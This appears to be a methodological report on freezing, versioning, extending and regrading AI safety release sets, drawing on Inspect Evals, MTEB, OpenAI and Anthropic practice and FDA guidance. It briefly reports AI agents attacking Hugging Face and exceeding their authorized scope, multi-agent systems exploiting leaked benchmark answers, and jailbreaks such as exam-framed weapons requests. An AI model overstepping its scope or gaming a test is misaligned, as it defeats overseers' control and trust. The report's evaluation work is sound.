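split:          split.csv, sha256 77c0...e5b8
grader_model:   judge-2026-06-11, temperature 0
grader_prompt:  grader.txt, sha256 d912...4a07
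scoring_code:   score.py, sha256 0c5f...b6d1
system_prompt:  system.txt, sha256 e83a...2297
sampling:       temperature 1.0, at most 8000 tokens
attempts:       1 per prompt
tools:          none
time_limit:     180 seconds per answer
environment:    container image, sha256 58be...03fd
missing:        2 retries if no answer arrives, then unsafe
cut_off:        grade the answer as written
pass_rule:      at most 10 unsafe prompts out of 1000
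```

The version number is explained below. A token is a word or part of a word. A container image is a packaged copy of all the software the test needs. The pass rule uses a count, so no rounding is needed.

### What a hash shows

A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

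One hash can therefore cover the entire set. If someone changes the label on prompt 412, the hash of the label file no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they update the manifest as well, its own hash changes, and it no longer matches the copy held outside the team. (The manifest can't contain its own hash, because writing it in would change the file.)

A file's hash changes even if only its formatting does. When Wang and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their malicious skills by comparing SHA-256 hashes, 7,562 remained. Ignoring differences in formatting removed another 23. The exact comparison is better for a release set, because a model may react to an extra line break and a person would have to judge whether the change matters.

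A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier. It does not show that the labels are correct or that the run used the file. It also doesn't show when the file was hashed, so someone outside the team should record the time. If a developer freezes five sets, scores the candidate on all of them and presents only the one it passed, that set's hash will still match. To prevent this, the developer has to announce before the run which version it will use.

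Schröder's exam had the same hash in every result but was still misleading. It consisted of questions that the original model had failed, so nearly any change to the model could only improve the score. After one round of training, four versions of the model went from 12 correct answers to between 92 and 131. On a new exam without that selection, the first round raised the average only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Schröder also designed later experiments after seeing earlier results on the same exam, and acknowledges that this can cause overfitting.

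The software that ran the exam also signed each result with a secret key so that the program doing the training couldn't forge one. Schröder notes that the key doesn't protect against the people running the experiment, because they hold it. Hashes likewise don't protect against a laboratory that keeps the only copy of them.

### How benchmark maintainers number their versions

A hash shows that something changed but not whether the change affects scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests with a fixed set of tasks that the company tracks across model generations, and the effect on scores is what matters for such comparisons.

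The UK government's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a program for running AI evaluations, and Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for it. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives every task a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could make a model's new results not comparable with its old ones, such as a change to the data, prompts or scoring, or a bug fix that affects results. The letter advances when a change affects only how people run the task. For example, renaming a setting from "max_toks" to "max_tokens" turns 3-D into 3-E, because old commands stop working but scores stay the same. Neither the number nor the letter goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C but never 2-A.

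Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates this with MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on machine learning competitions. On 19 February 2026, version 3-A dropped a whale-recognition competition because it was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit to 6 minutes per item and let users set the amount of memory and processing power. The number rose from 3 to 4 because a model with more time may score higher. If GPT-4o was tested under version 3 and GPT-5 under version 4, some or all of GPT-5's lead could come from the extra time.

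Inspect Evals recommends running either the older model on the new version or the newer model on the old one. A bridging run means scoring the same model on both versions to measure the effect of the change. In the guide's made-up figures, GPT-4o gets 0.909 on version 3 and 0.920 on version 4, each with a standard error of about 0.06. The 0.011 difference is much smaller than the noise, so a bridging run on a small set can easily fail to detect a real change.

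Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* states that two results with the same version number are comparable. This holds only if nobody changed the settings at run time. Inspect's *Task Configuration* explains that a temperature given when starting a run overrides the one in the task. Inspect also lets a task's author leave the system prompt, the grader's prompt and the grader model for users to choose. Two teams running version 4-B of MLE-bench can give their agents different amounts of memory. A release set therefore needs a manifest that fixes these settings.

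The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests models that turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can compare meanings. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark keeps separate versions for tasks, datasets, models and its own code, and records the versions of the benchmark, datasets and models used for each result. This makes it easier to trace a change in scores. The maintainers still had trouble reproducing published results, because some models are designed to take a particular phrase before each text. The BGE models scored much worse until MTEB supported those phrases.

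Separate numbers help only if maintainers use them consistently. Chung and colleagues admit that they sometimes made breaking changes in releases numbered as small updates, which users found confusing and frustrating. Inspect Evals could cause similar confusion because the collection as a whole has its own version number. Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes a scorer fix as the smallest kind of update to the collection, although the same fix can make a task's old and new scores incomparable.

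Material from outside the set can change after the set is frozen. OSWorld 2.0 includes its own copies of 31 web services, such as email and banking, because live websites change their layout, block automated visitors and can't be reset to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues collected skills from 13 public sources and fixed the version of each source. Every record keeps its original label, source version and hashes under a permanent identifier. The sources disagreed about whether 34 of the skills were malicious, so they left those skills out of the main test but kept them for later checks. This is a good model for a release set because someone who questions the final labels can see which cases were in dispute.

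### When a change needs a new version

Any change to an item in the manifest, however small, creates a new version of the release set. The people making a change are badly placed to decide that it is too small to count, and the hash will differ anyway. The only remaining decision is whether to change the version's number or only its letter.

The version number should change if the new version could give any model a different score or verdict. This report adds the verdict condition to the Inspect Evals rule, which applies to benchmarks that have no pass mark. Raising the limit from 10 to 11, for example, leaves every score comparable but changes what a pass means.

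Changes to what the model receives, such as the prompts, tools or time limits, should always change the number, because stored answers can't show how a model would have responded to different wording. If the scoring code changes, the team can rerun it on stored verdicts and compare the results. A new letter is enough if the change only renamed a column and every result is identical. Identical results are weaker evidence if the team rewrote the counting rules, because the next candidate may produce a case that none of the stored answers contained. When in doubt, the team should change the number, which requires little work beyond a bridging run.

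The version stays the same when the team restores conditions that the manifest already specifies. If a server crashes halfway through a run, the team can repeat the missing part under version 7-A and record that it did. But if the team discovers that a time limit of 180 seconds is too short and raises it to 300, the set becomes version 8-A, even if everyone agrees that they had always intended 300.

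Sensible safety precautions can also require a new version if they change the test, for example by removing the model's internet access. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many tests that gave models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still needed it.

### Keeping a set private and checkable

A developer that keeps its set private can publish the manifest's hash before scoring, so that outsiders have to take less on trust. The hash reveals nothing useful about the prompts, and if the developer later alters the files, they will no longer match it. An auditor who receives the files in confidence can recompute the hashes and check that the manifest's hash matches the published one. Cryptographers call this a commitment, and it is well established in their field, but there is no well-known case of an AI laboratory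 publishing one for its safety release set.

The developer could also publish the manifest while keeping the files private. Outsiders would then see the grader, the settings and the pass rule. When version 8-A appears, they could also see that the label file had changed and the prompts had not, which they can't learn from current model cards. The drawback is that a team could use a published pass rule to work out how far it can go and still pass. The researchers who recommend private tests would keep the thresholds secret too.

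The developer should avoid publishing a separate plain hash for each prompt, because anyone who suspected that a particular prompt was in the set could hash it and look for a match. Adding a long random string to each prompt before hashing prevents this, as long as the strings stay secret. The same precaution protects short files that someone might guess, such as a system prompt.

The random strings let an auditor check the set without seeing all of it. The developer hands over a list of 1,000 hashes, each made from a prompt, its label and its random string. The auditor picks 50 at random, and the developer reveals the prompts, labels and strings for only those 50. If 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the auditor has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. This is a reasonable check for widespread problems but a poor one for a handful of altered labels, which is enough to change the verdict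 in a test with a limit of 10.

### How a bad freeze shows

A floating name refers to different things at different times. If the manifest gives the grader as "judge-latest", the provider can replace the model behind that name without telling anyone. A candidate with 9 unsafe answers under the March grader might have 12 under the June one. This shows up when the verdicts on a stored set of answers change although the manifest has not. The right response is to give the task a new version. An example entry in the Inspect Evals policy does this for a fix to how the software selects the grader for StrongREJECT, a test of how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards.

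A dated model name is better, but users still have to trust the provider to keep serving the same version. Chung and colleagues make this point about the models that MTEB tests over the internet. If the grader is a model the developer can download, the manifest can include the hash of its files.

Datasets have the same weakness. MTEB's maintainers issue a new version of a dataset when they find wrong labels or duplicates, so a test that always fetched the latest version would change with each correction. Naming an exact version prevents that, but the data can still disappear, as the whale competition did from MLE-bench. It is safest to keep a complete copy of the data next to the manifest.

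Missing rows can make a candidate look safer than it is. Suppose a candidate would give 12 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, with one attempt each, but 50 answers time out, including 3 of the unsafe ones. If the scoring code ignores the missing rows, it counts 9 unsafe answers out of 950 and reports 0.95%, which looks like a pass under a 1.0% limit. A careful reader could spot the error, because with 1,000 answers every possible rate is a multiple of 0.1%. The team can catch it by comparing the number of prompts with the number of verdicts before calculating anything.

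The cause may be in software that the team didn't write. Recent fixes to Inspect include one for a function for reading results that left out items added while a test was running, and another for requests that failed with newer versions of an OpenAI code library. The first bug probably wouldn't affect a frozen set, which shouldn't gain items during a run, but the second could cause missing answers after a routine update.

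Traces of earlier runs can change a score as well. Martin warns that a leftover file, or the version history of some code, can give an agent the answer. In a safety test, a file from the previous run might also show the model that it is being tested. Each item should start from a fresh copy of the environment, and the manifest should include that copy's hash.

The team can catch many of these faults by occasionally rerunning the public model from the trial. If that model gave 4 and 5 unsafe answers in the two trial runs and now gives 14 under the same version, chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Something that affects the score has probably changed without being recorded in the manifest, and the team should find it before scoring another candidate.

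## Adding and removing test items

After a team freezes version 7-A of its release set, it keeps learning about dangers that the set doesn't test for. The team adds items for those dangers to the next version, 8-A, and removes some old items to make room.

### Where new items come from

Some test items come from incidents, red-teaming or complaints. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when a task is very hard or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a factual accuracy test that uses conversations users of earlier models had flagged as wrong.

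New product features need new test items because they create new ways to do harm. OpenAI separately tests conversations in which ChatGPT can act through connected services, where the danger may lie in an action rather than in the text of the answer. New policies also need new items. The August update introduced tests for users under 18, for whom OpenAI has stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods, so an answer that is fine for an adult may need a different label for a younger user.

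A test set that nobody extends can miss a decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its coding product in April 2026 to limit the length of the model's replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them and withdrew the instruction. These tests measured coding quality, not safety. A drop on one test among many could be chance, and Anthropic doesn't give the margin of error, but its original tests could not have settled whether the instruction lowered quality.

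### Why new items wait, and what can't wait

Suppose a candidate gives 9 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts and passes under the 1.0% limit. Red-teamers then attack it for a day and find five more prompts that it answers unsafely. Adding those five raises the rate to 14 in 1,005, or 1.4%, and the candidate fails. The new rate means very little, because the red-teamers chose prompts that the candidate had failed. If they had attacked the previous model instead, they might have found five prompts that the candidate answers safely.

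Attacker models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed adversarial set to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse fewer of them than Astra. Because selecting items this way can bias comparisons between models, new items are held for the next version.

The team should test a severe failure immediately, apart from the frozen set. If a red-teamer gets usable instructions for a chemical weapon by presenting the request as an exam question, the team repeats the prompt, tries other wordings and runs them on the model that is already public. If the public model fails too, users are already exposed, and holding back the candidate will not protect them. The finding stays out of the frozen count, so the team records a pass on 7-A with 9 unsafe answers and, separately, a finding that blocks the release.

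A repair produces a new candidate, which needs a full run on 7-A as well as a retest of the attack. The number of attempts in the retest matters because an attack that originally worked one time in ten would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. It would fail thirty times in a row about 4% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar routine for reported jailbreaks, in which staff reproduce the attack, mitigate it and test again. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, and paused work that did not yet comply with its new safeguards. OpenAI does not explain how it combines the results of such tests with those of its older ones.

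### Admitting an item

The following steps are recommended practice. No laboratory has published a full admission procedure for its release set.

1. Write down the reason, meaning what the item tests that the set doesn't already cover. An expectation that the candidate will pass or fail is not a reason.
2. Record the source, including which model's failure led to the item.
3. Have two people label the item independently, before they see any model's answer to it. If they can't agree, leave it out.
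4. Look for duplicates and near-duplicates in the set.
5. Check whether the item, or something close to it, is in the training data or the development set.
6. Assign the item to a risk category, such as weapons or fraud.

Near-duplicates can give one weakness too much weight. If 15 rewordings of one jailbreak are added to a set that allows at most 10 unsafe answers, that jailbreak alone can make a model fail, and a model trained to resist it gains 15 safe answers. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, so someone has to group the variants by the attack they use.

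The same grouping helps prevent leakage. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for machine learning programs that detect faults in power grids, divides simulated recordings into short overlapping windows but keeps all the windows from one simulation in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a program could be trained on one window and tested on an almost identical one. An attack and its rewordings are related in much the same way. When a red-teamer finds a new attack, the developers usually want to train against it, so the team should assign the whole family of prompts either to the developers for training or to the release set.

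OpenAI took half of its fixed adversarial prompts from an attacker model not used to generate training data, to test whether Astra's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Where an item came from affects how much a good score means. Astra's 0% on the test that followed the Hugging Face incident would be less impressive if OpenAI had trained the model on similar scenarios. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and how one of them related to training and to the incident.

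### How easy items dilute failures

Suppose a candidate passes if at most 1% of its answers are unsafe. A candidate that gives 12 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts fails, at 1.2%. If the team adds 300 easy prompts and the candidate answers all of them safely, its rate falls to 12 in 1,300, or 0.92%, and it passes. In general, a failing candidate with *u* unsafe answers to *n* prompts and a limit of *L* passes after *u*/*L* − *n* easy additions. Here that is 12/0.01 − 1,000, or 200.

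A limit written as a count, such as the 10 unsafe answers allowed in version 7-A, doesn't have this problem until the set grows and someone has to choose a new limit. The obvious choice for 1,300 prompts is 13, and the candidate would pass under that limit.

Separate limits for each category help, as in this example.

| Category | Unsafe answers before | Category limit | After 300 easy additions |
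|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 of 200 | 4 | 1 of 200 |
| Hacking | 8 of 300 | 5 | 8 of 300 |
| Burglary and fraud | 3 of 500 | 7 | 3 of 800 |
| Whole set | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 1.0% overall | 12 of 1,300 (0.92%) |

The additions bring the overall rate within its limit, but the candidate still fails on hacking, with 8 unsafe answers against a limit of 5. If the category limits were percentages, the team could lower the unsafe rate for hacking by adding easy hacking prompts. Fixed category sizes prevent this. With hacking fixed at 300 prompts, the team can add a new prompt only if it removes an old one, and it has to justify both changes.

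Category limits need some slack because small counts vary so much. Dividing the overall limit of 10 in proportion would allow 2, 3 and 5 unsafe answers. A model with a true unsafe rate of 0.5% in every category would pass the overall limit about 99% of the time, but it would meet all three of those category limits only about 82% of the time. It would meet the looser limits in the table about 99% of the time. Because the looser limits add up to 16, the team still needs the overall limit of 10 in 1,000.

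Merging categories can undo this protection. If the team combined hacking with burglary and fraud and added their limits together, the candidate's 11 unsafe answers would fall under the combined limit of 12. There can be good reasons to merge. OpenAI combined its "hate" and "harassment" tests in the GPT-5.6 card because they overlapped, and said so beside the results. A team with category limits should merge categories only in a new version and keep reporting the old ones for at least one release.

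### Retiring an item

Valid reasons for removing an item are that it has leaked, that it has become obsolete (for example, it concerns a product feature that no longer exists) or that every model passes it. The candidate's failure on an item is not a valid reason. Removing failed items lowers the rate of unsafe answers even faster than adding easy prompts. The candidate with 12 unsafe answers would need 200 easy additions to pass, but only three removals, which would leave 9 unsafe answers in 997, or 0.9%.

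A team may give a true reason for removing an item and still be using it as an excuse to discard a failure. If the team checks only the 12 failed prompts for leaks, it may well find three that have leaked, while another 40 leaked prompts that the candidate passed stay in the set. The team should apply each retirement criterion to every item, preferably without knowing the candidate's results, and should make the removals in the next version. A leak is also a poor excuse for an unsafe answer, because a model that has seen a prompt in training has usually had more chance to learn to refuse it.

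A team can sometimes fix a leak and keep the item. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, and some of its answers have leaked online. After publishing its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 problems that a multi-agent version of the system had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent version, it marked three such solutions as wrong. This was a capability test, but the method also suits a safety set with web access, because it removes the unfair advantage without changing the number of items scored.

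Items that every model passes are harder to decide about. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it wrote that its recent models handled its standard set of prohibited requests almost perfectly. The set no longer helped detect small improvements, so OpenAI planned to stop publishing it and report a harder one. With Astra, OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, saying that recent models had saturated them. This was clearly true of one test, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 1.000 out of 1, but two months earlier OpenAI had reported only 0.910 for Sol on the other. Astra may have scored much higher, but its card doesn't give the figure.

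Such items can still reveal a decline, which is why OpenAI retests its models on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But these easy prompts also lower the overall failure rate. If every model passes the same 400 of the 1,000 prompts, a limit of 10 failures allows a 1.7% failure rate on the other 600.

The best solution is to move these items into a regression set with its own, much stricter limit on failures. A limit of zero would be too strict for most of them. If a good model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each of 400 prompts, it has a 33% chance of at least one failure, but less than a 1% chance of more than two. A limit of two is therefore reasonable, except for the few prompts where a single unsafe answer would be severe, which should have a limit of zero.

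### Comparing scores across versions

In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a hallucination benchmark called BridgeBench, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy to 68.3%, and presented this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The figures are poor evidence of a decline, because most of the tasks in the second test were new. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the first run had used 6 tasks and the retest 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, which he thought could easily be noise. (VentureBeat doesn't explain why the first run has two different scores, 83.3% and 87.6%.) Some users did have a real grievance, as Anthropic later traced a decline in its coding products to three changes it had made, but it found no problem with the API, the service that gives outside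 software access to its models.

A bridging run scores the same model on both versions of a test set, so that a change in the prompts isn't mistaken for a change in the model. Suppose version 8-A replaces 50 of the 1,000 prompts in version 7-A and keeps the other 950. The team has announced that 8-A will decide the release, and runs 7-A only for comparison.

| Prompts | Released model, unsafe answers | Candidate, unsafe answers |
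|---|---|---|
| 950 in both versions | 6 | 5 |
| 50 retired from 7-A | 0 | 0 |
| 50 new in 8-A | 9 | 3 |
| Total on 7-A | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) |
| Total on 8-A | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |

The candidate is slightly better than the released model on the old version and apparently much better on the new one. Without the bridging run, the team would compare the candidate's 0.8% on 8-A with the released model's old score of 0.6% and conclude that the candidate was worse.

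The size of that improvement depends on where the 50 prompts came from. If they came from attacks on the released model, its 9 failures are partly due to selection, and the gap of 6 exaggerates the candidate's progress. Testing a third model that wasn't used to find any of the prompts would be a fairer check. The released model's earlier pass still stands, but its 15 unsafe answers give the team a reason to look at the public product.

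If only the items have changed, the team can use one set of answers to the 950 shared prompts for both versions. Random variation on those prompts then can't affect the difference between the two versions' results. If the system prompt or the tools have also changed, the team has to run both versions in full.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, recommend running the same set of "anchor" candidates on both versions. If the scores shift by about the same amount and the rankings hold, maintainers may present the two versions as a linked series. Otherwise they should treat them as separate. In the table, the ranking holds but the shifts are 9 and 3, so a chart should not join the scores on 7-A and 8-A with a line. Zhu and colleagues add that the versions can be linked this way only if the system under test is the same on both. Running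 a bare model on the old version and a model with its safeguards on the new one would not meet that condition.

The paper is a position paper about AI agents, and it states that safety evaluations need further study. An absolute limit is one reason for caution. If every model gave exactly 6 more unsafe answers on 8-A, the versions would count as linked, but the candidate would go from 5 unsafe answers to 11 and fail the limit.

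OpenAI did something close to a bridging run in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix to the existing card. Its GPT-5.6 card describes a case without a bridging run, in which OpenAI changed its forecasting method so much that it could no longer fairly check its earlier forecast of how often GPT-5.5 would produce prohibited content in real use.

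Some additions need no bridge. Oelhaf and colleagues report results separately for each task, power grid and test procedure, with no overall score, so adding a grid can leave every existing result valid. Changing labels, metrics or data splits requires a new version. Their version 1.1.0 introduced new splits for testing whether a program trained on some grids works on another. Results that depended on those splits got the new version number, and those for training and testing on the same grid kept the old one.

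A release set with category limits can add a category and keep its existing category results comparable. If version 8-A added 100 prompts on child safety with their own limit, and the overall limit still covered only the original 1,000, results on weapons and hacking would remain comparable between 7-A and 8-A. The overall verdicts would no longer be comparable, because a model could now also fail on child safety. The set therefore needs a new version number, and a model that passed 7-A has no result on child safety until someone runs those 100 prompts.

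## Correcting labels and changing the grader

A wrong label affects every run until someone corrects it. With a limit of 10 unsafe answers in 1,000, wrong labels on 1% of the prompts could use up a safe model's whole allowance or hide 10 real failures by an unsafe one. A developer therefore has to allow some corrections, but it has to choose which labels to check without basing that choice on a candidate model's results.

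### Mistakes in carefully built test sets

The best figures come from tests of capability, not safety. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model repairs real software and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI built it in 2024 from 1,699 problems, after three experts had independently reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 26, they checked for features that the description had left out.

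The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model often failed and which are therefore more likely to have overly strict tests. If the other 362 problems are sound, the error rate for the whole set is 16.4%.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Those counts are 27% and 34% of all 731 tasks, although neither group reviewed the 445 that the filter had passed. This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named such tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' figure was 4.1%.

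FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review of the whole set had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, thought most of the flags were right but waited for people to check them before releasing corrected scores. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI kept the old version available. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the new version and the rankings stayed similar.

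Safety sets may have higher or lower error rates than these. A wrong answer key in mathematics mostly marks right answers wrong, so correcting it raises scores. But a wrong safety label can just as easily pass a dangerous answer as fail a safe one, so correcting it may raise or lower scores.

### Four faults and their remedies

When someone objects that an answer counted as unsafe is fine, the cause could be any of four faults. The examples below use the prompts about opening a door without a key.

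| Fault | Example | Remedy | What to run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The policy allows lock-picking advice for one's own door, but the label calls it unsafe | Correct the label | The grader, on every model's stored answer to that prompt |
| Ambiguous item | The prompt doesn't indicate whose door it is | Rewrite or retire the prompt | Every model, on the rewritten prompt |
| Changed content policy | The developer decides to stop giving lock-picking advice to anyone | Relabel every prompt the new policy affects | The grader, on every model's stored answers to those prompts |
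| Faulty grader | The label is right, but the grader flags any mention of a lock pick | Repair or replace the grader | The grader, on all stored answers from every model |

A wrong label is easy to confuse with a changed policy, and a team that wants its candidate to pass has a reason to present a policy change as a correction, because correcting a mistake sounds more urgent than adopting a new rule. The team can tell the two apart by comparing the label with the policy that was in force when it froze the set. The label was wrong if it contradicts that policy. If it matches and people now want a different label, the policy has changed, and earlier results remain correct under the old one.

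A policy change can also make the grader outdated. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety checks to new policies, points out that classifiers trained to recognize unsafe text retain the norms of their training data and probably need costly retraining when the rules change. Relabelling the prompts without checking such a grader would leave it applying the old policy.

An item is ambiguous if two experts who apply the same written policy still disagree about its label. Choosing the more lenient reading after a failing result would be a policy decision, even if it were recorded as a label correction.

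### What happens when only the failures get a second look

Suppose a candidate has 14 recorded unsafe answers and fails. The team re-reads those 14, correctly relabels 4 as harmless, and reports 10, which is a pass.

But the team has not looked at the 986 recorded passes. When reviewers read those too, they find 5 unsafe answers that the grader missed. The count of unsafe answers becomes 14 − 4 + 5 = 15, and the candidate fails.

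| | Grader recorded unsafe | Grader recorded safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really unsafe | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Really safe | 4 | 981 | 985 |

The grader wrongly flagged 4 of 985 safe answers (0.4%) but missed 5 of 15 unsafe ones (33%). Someone who re-read only the flagged answers would have concluded that the grader was too strict.

Reading a random sample of the passes takes less work, but it can't settle a close result. A sample of 100 has a 59% chance of containing none of the 5 missed failures, and the team would need to read about 445 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the team reads 200 and finds one missed failure, the best estimate is about 5 among all the passes, but the true number could plausibly be as high as about 25. Someone has to read all 986 passes if a correction could turn a fail into a pass, but a sample is enough for noticing that a grader has become unreliable.

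### A relabelling procedure

The following is recommended practice, and laboratories have not published anything equivalent for their release sets.

1. Save the original answers, verdicts and count.
2. Have two people work out the correct label for each disputed prompt from the written policy, before they see any model's answer.
3. Mix the candidate's answers with those of at least one other model, and remove the model names and the recorded verdicts.
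4. Include the recorded passes as well as the failures. If the correction can't change a verdict, a random sample of passes is enough, with its size fixed in advance.
5. Have two people judge each answer independently.
6. Give disagreements to a third person, who doesn't know which of the two gave which judgement.
7. Apply all the corrections, in both directions, to every model whose result they could affect, and report the old and new counts together.

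Hiding the verdicts from reviewers achieves nothing if they receive only answers marked as failures, because they will soon work out what the answers have in common. Including answers marked as passes makes it possible to hide the verdicts, and also lets reviewers find failures that were wrongly passed.

A second judgement helps because a mistake gets through only if both reviewers make it. If each reviewer wrongly clears an unsafe answer 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will clear it 1% of the time. Reviewers who share an office and a training manual probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure is higher. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers judge each task before they saw the automated analysis or the models' attempts. This is worth copying, because a reviewer who reads someone else's conclusion first is no longer judging independently.

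*HandsOnAid* (2026), a study of an offline first-aid assistant, applied similar precautions to four AI graders. The researchers replaced each version's name with a hash and restored the names only when they added up the results. They fixed the graders' instructions before the graders scored any real answers. To test the graders, they also mixed 45 planted answers in with 287 real ones, including fluent but unhelpful answers and six with deliberate safety violations. All four graders passed every check, which suggests that the planted answers were too obvious to reveal which grader was best. Planted answers can test human reviewers in the same way, and some should be difficult to score.

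### How drug laboratories treat a failing result

Drug manufacturers also have an interest in explaining away a failed test. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) gives guidance on when a laboratory may set aside a failed chemical test of a drug. The guidance is not binding, but parts of it restate binding regulations.

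The laboratory has to investigate every failing result, even if the company has already rejected the batch. It first checks for its own errors, such as a spilled sample or a faulty instrument. It may invalidate the result only if it has documented an event that can reasonably explain the failure. If it finds no error, it can't discard the failing result in favour of a passing retest, and whoever decides on the batch has to consider both results.

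FDA inspectors have found companies repeating a test until it passed and ignoring the earlier failures, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance". FDA therefore wants companies to write down the maximum number of retests in advance, and often wants a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, to do them. It also warns against averaging the results. If a drug must contain at least 90% of the stated dose and three tests give 89%, 90% and 91%, the average passes, but the retests tend to confirm that the first result was right. An AI team that gets 12, 10 and 8 unsafe answers in three runs should not report an average of 10 as a pass either.

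The agency also tells analysts not to finish a test they already expect to invalidate just to see the result. A team that notices a broken grader halfway through a run should likewise stop, rather than wait to see whether the score is worth keeping.

FDA leaves some room for judgement. In its example, a first result of 89.5% falls just below the limit, and seven retests all come out close to 99%. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong with the laboratory or the factory, the company may conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch, though FDA urges it to err on the side of caution.

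Two differences limit the comparison. First, a laboratory error often leaves physical evidence, while a dispute about a label may be purely a matter of opinion. The closest substitute for a documented laboratory error is a sentence in the written policy that the label contradicts. Second, FDA requires an investigation only when a result fails. The agency advises caution about results that barely pass, but a team that copied the guidance exactly would still look much harder for false alarms than for missed failures.

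### Replacing the grader can decide the release

A new label changes one item, but a new grader can change the verdict on any answer in the set. *SURE*, a study Han, Jung and Lee presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested how much a release decision depends on the grader. It used 12 grading set-ups ("judge policies") to score 10 pairs of models, each an old version and its update, on a frozen safety set. It then used a paired statistical test to decide whether to block each update.

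The test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. The number of graders that blocked a given update ranged from 0 to 11 out of 12, so whenever one grader blocked an update, another would have allowed it. Assuming that every rejection counts as a block, graders disagreed on at least 6 of the 10 updates, because five updates with at most 11 blocks each could account for only 55 rejections. The choice of statistical test made little difference, as other paired tests agreed with the default in 95 of 96 comparisons.

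Han and colleagues also had five people judge 300 cases blind, and the five agreed closely with one another. Comparing the graders with these judgements showed that some were stable but uninformative. A grader that calls every answer safe, for example, gives the same result every time. Consistency between runs is therefore a poor reason to choose a grader.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one grader model 12 differently worded prompts and found that wording alone shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points.

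*MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety testing, compared two grader models on the same 190 replies. GPT-4o graded 12.1% of the replies as full compliance with the harmful request, and GPT-5.2 graded 4.7% that way. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o marked the reply as compliant and GPT-5.2 did not. *MUSE* chose GPT-5.2 because it was the more conservative grader and because GPT-4o was already being used to write attacks and was one of the models under test. The lower figure is conservative as evidence that an attack works, but it favors a developer who claims that a model is safe.

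A grader that works on one model may not work on the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested AI graders on 6,442 answers with verified human labels and found that, on adversarial attacks, they did only slightly better than chance on average. This was partly because graders checked on one model's answers became less accurate on those of another model with a different style. A team should therefore compare the grader with human judgements on some of the candidate's own answers, as well as on those of older models.

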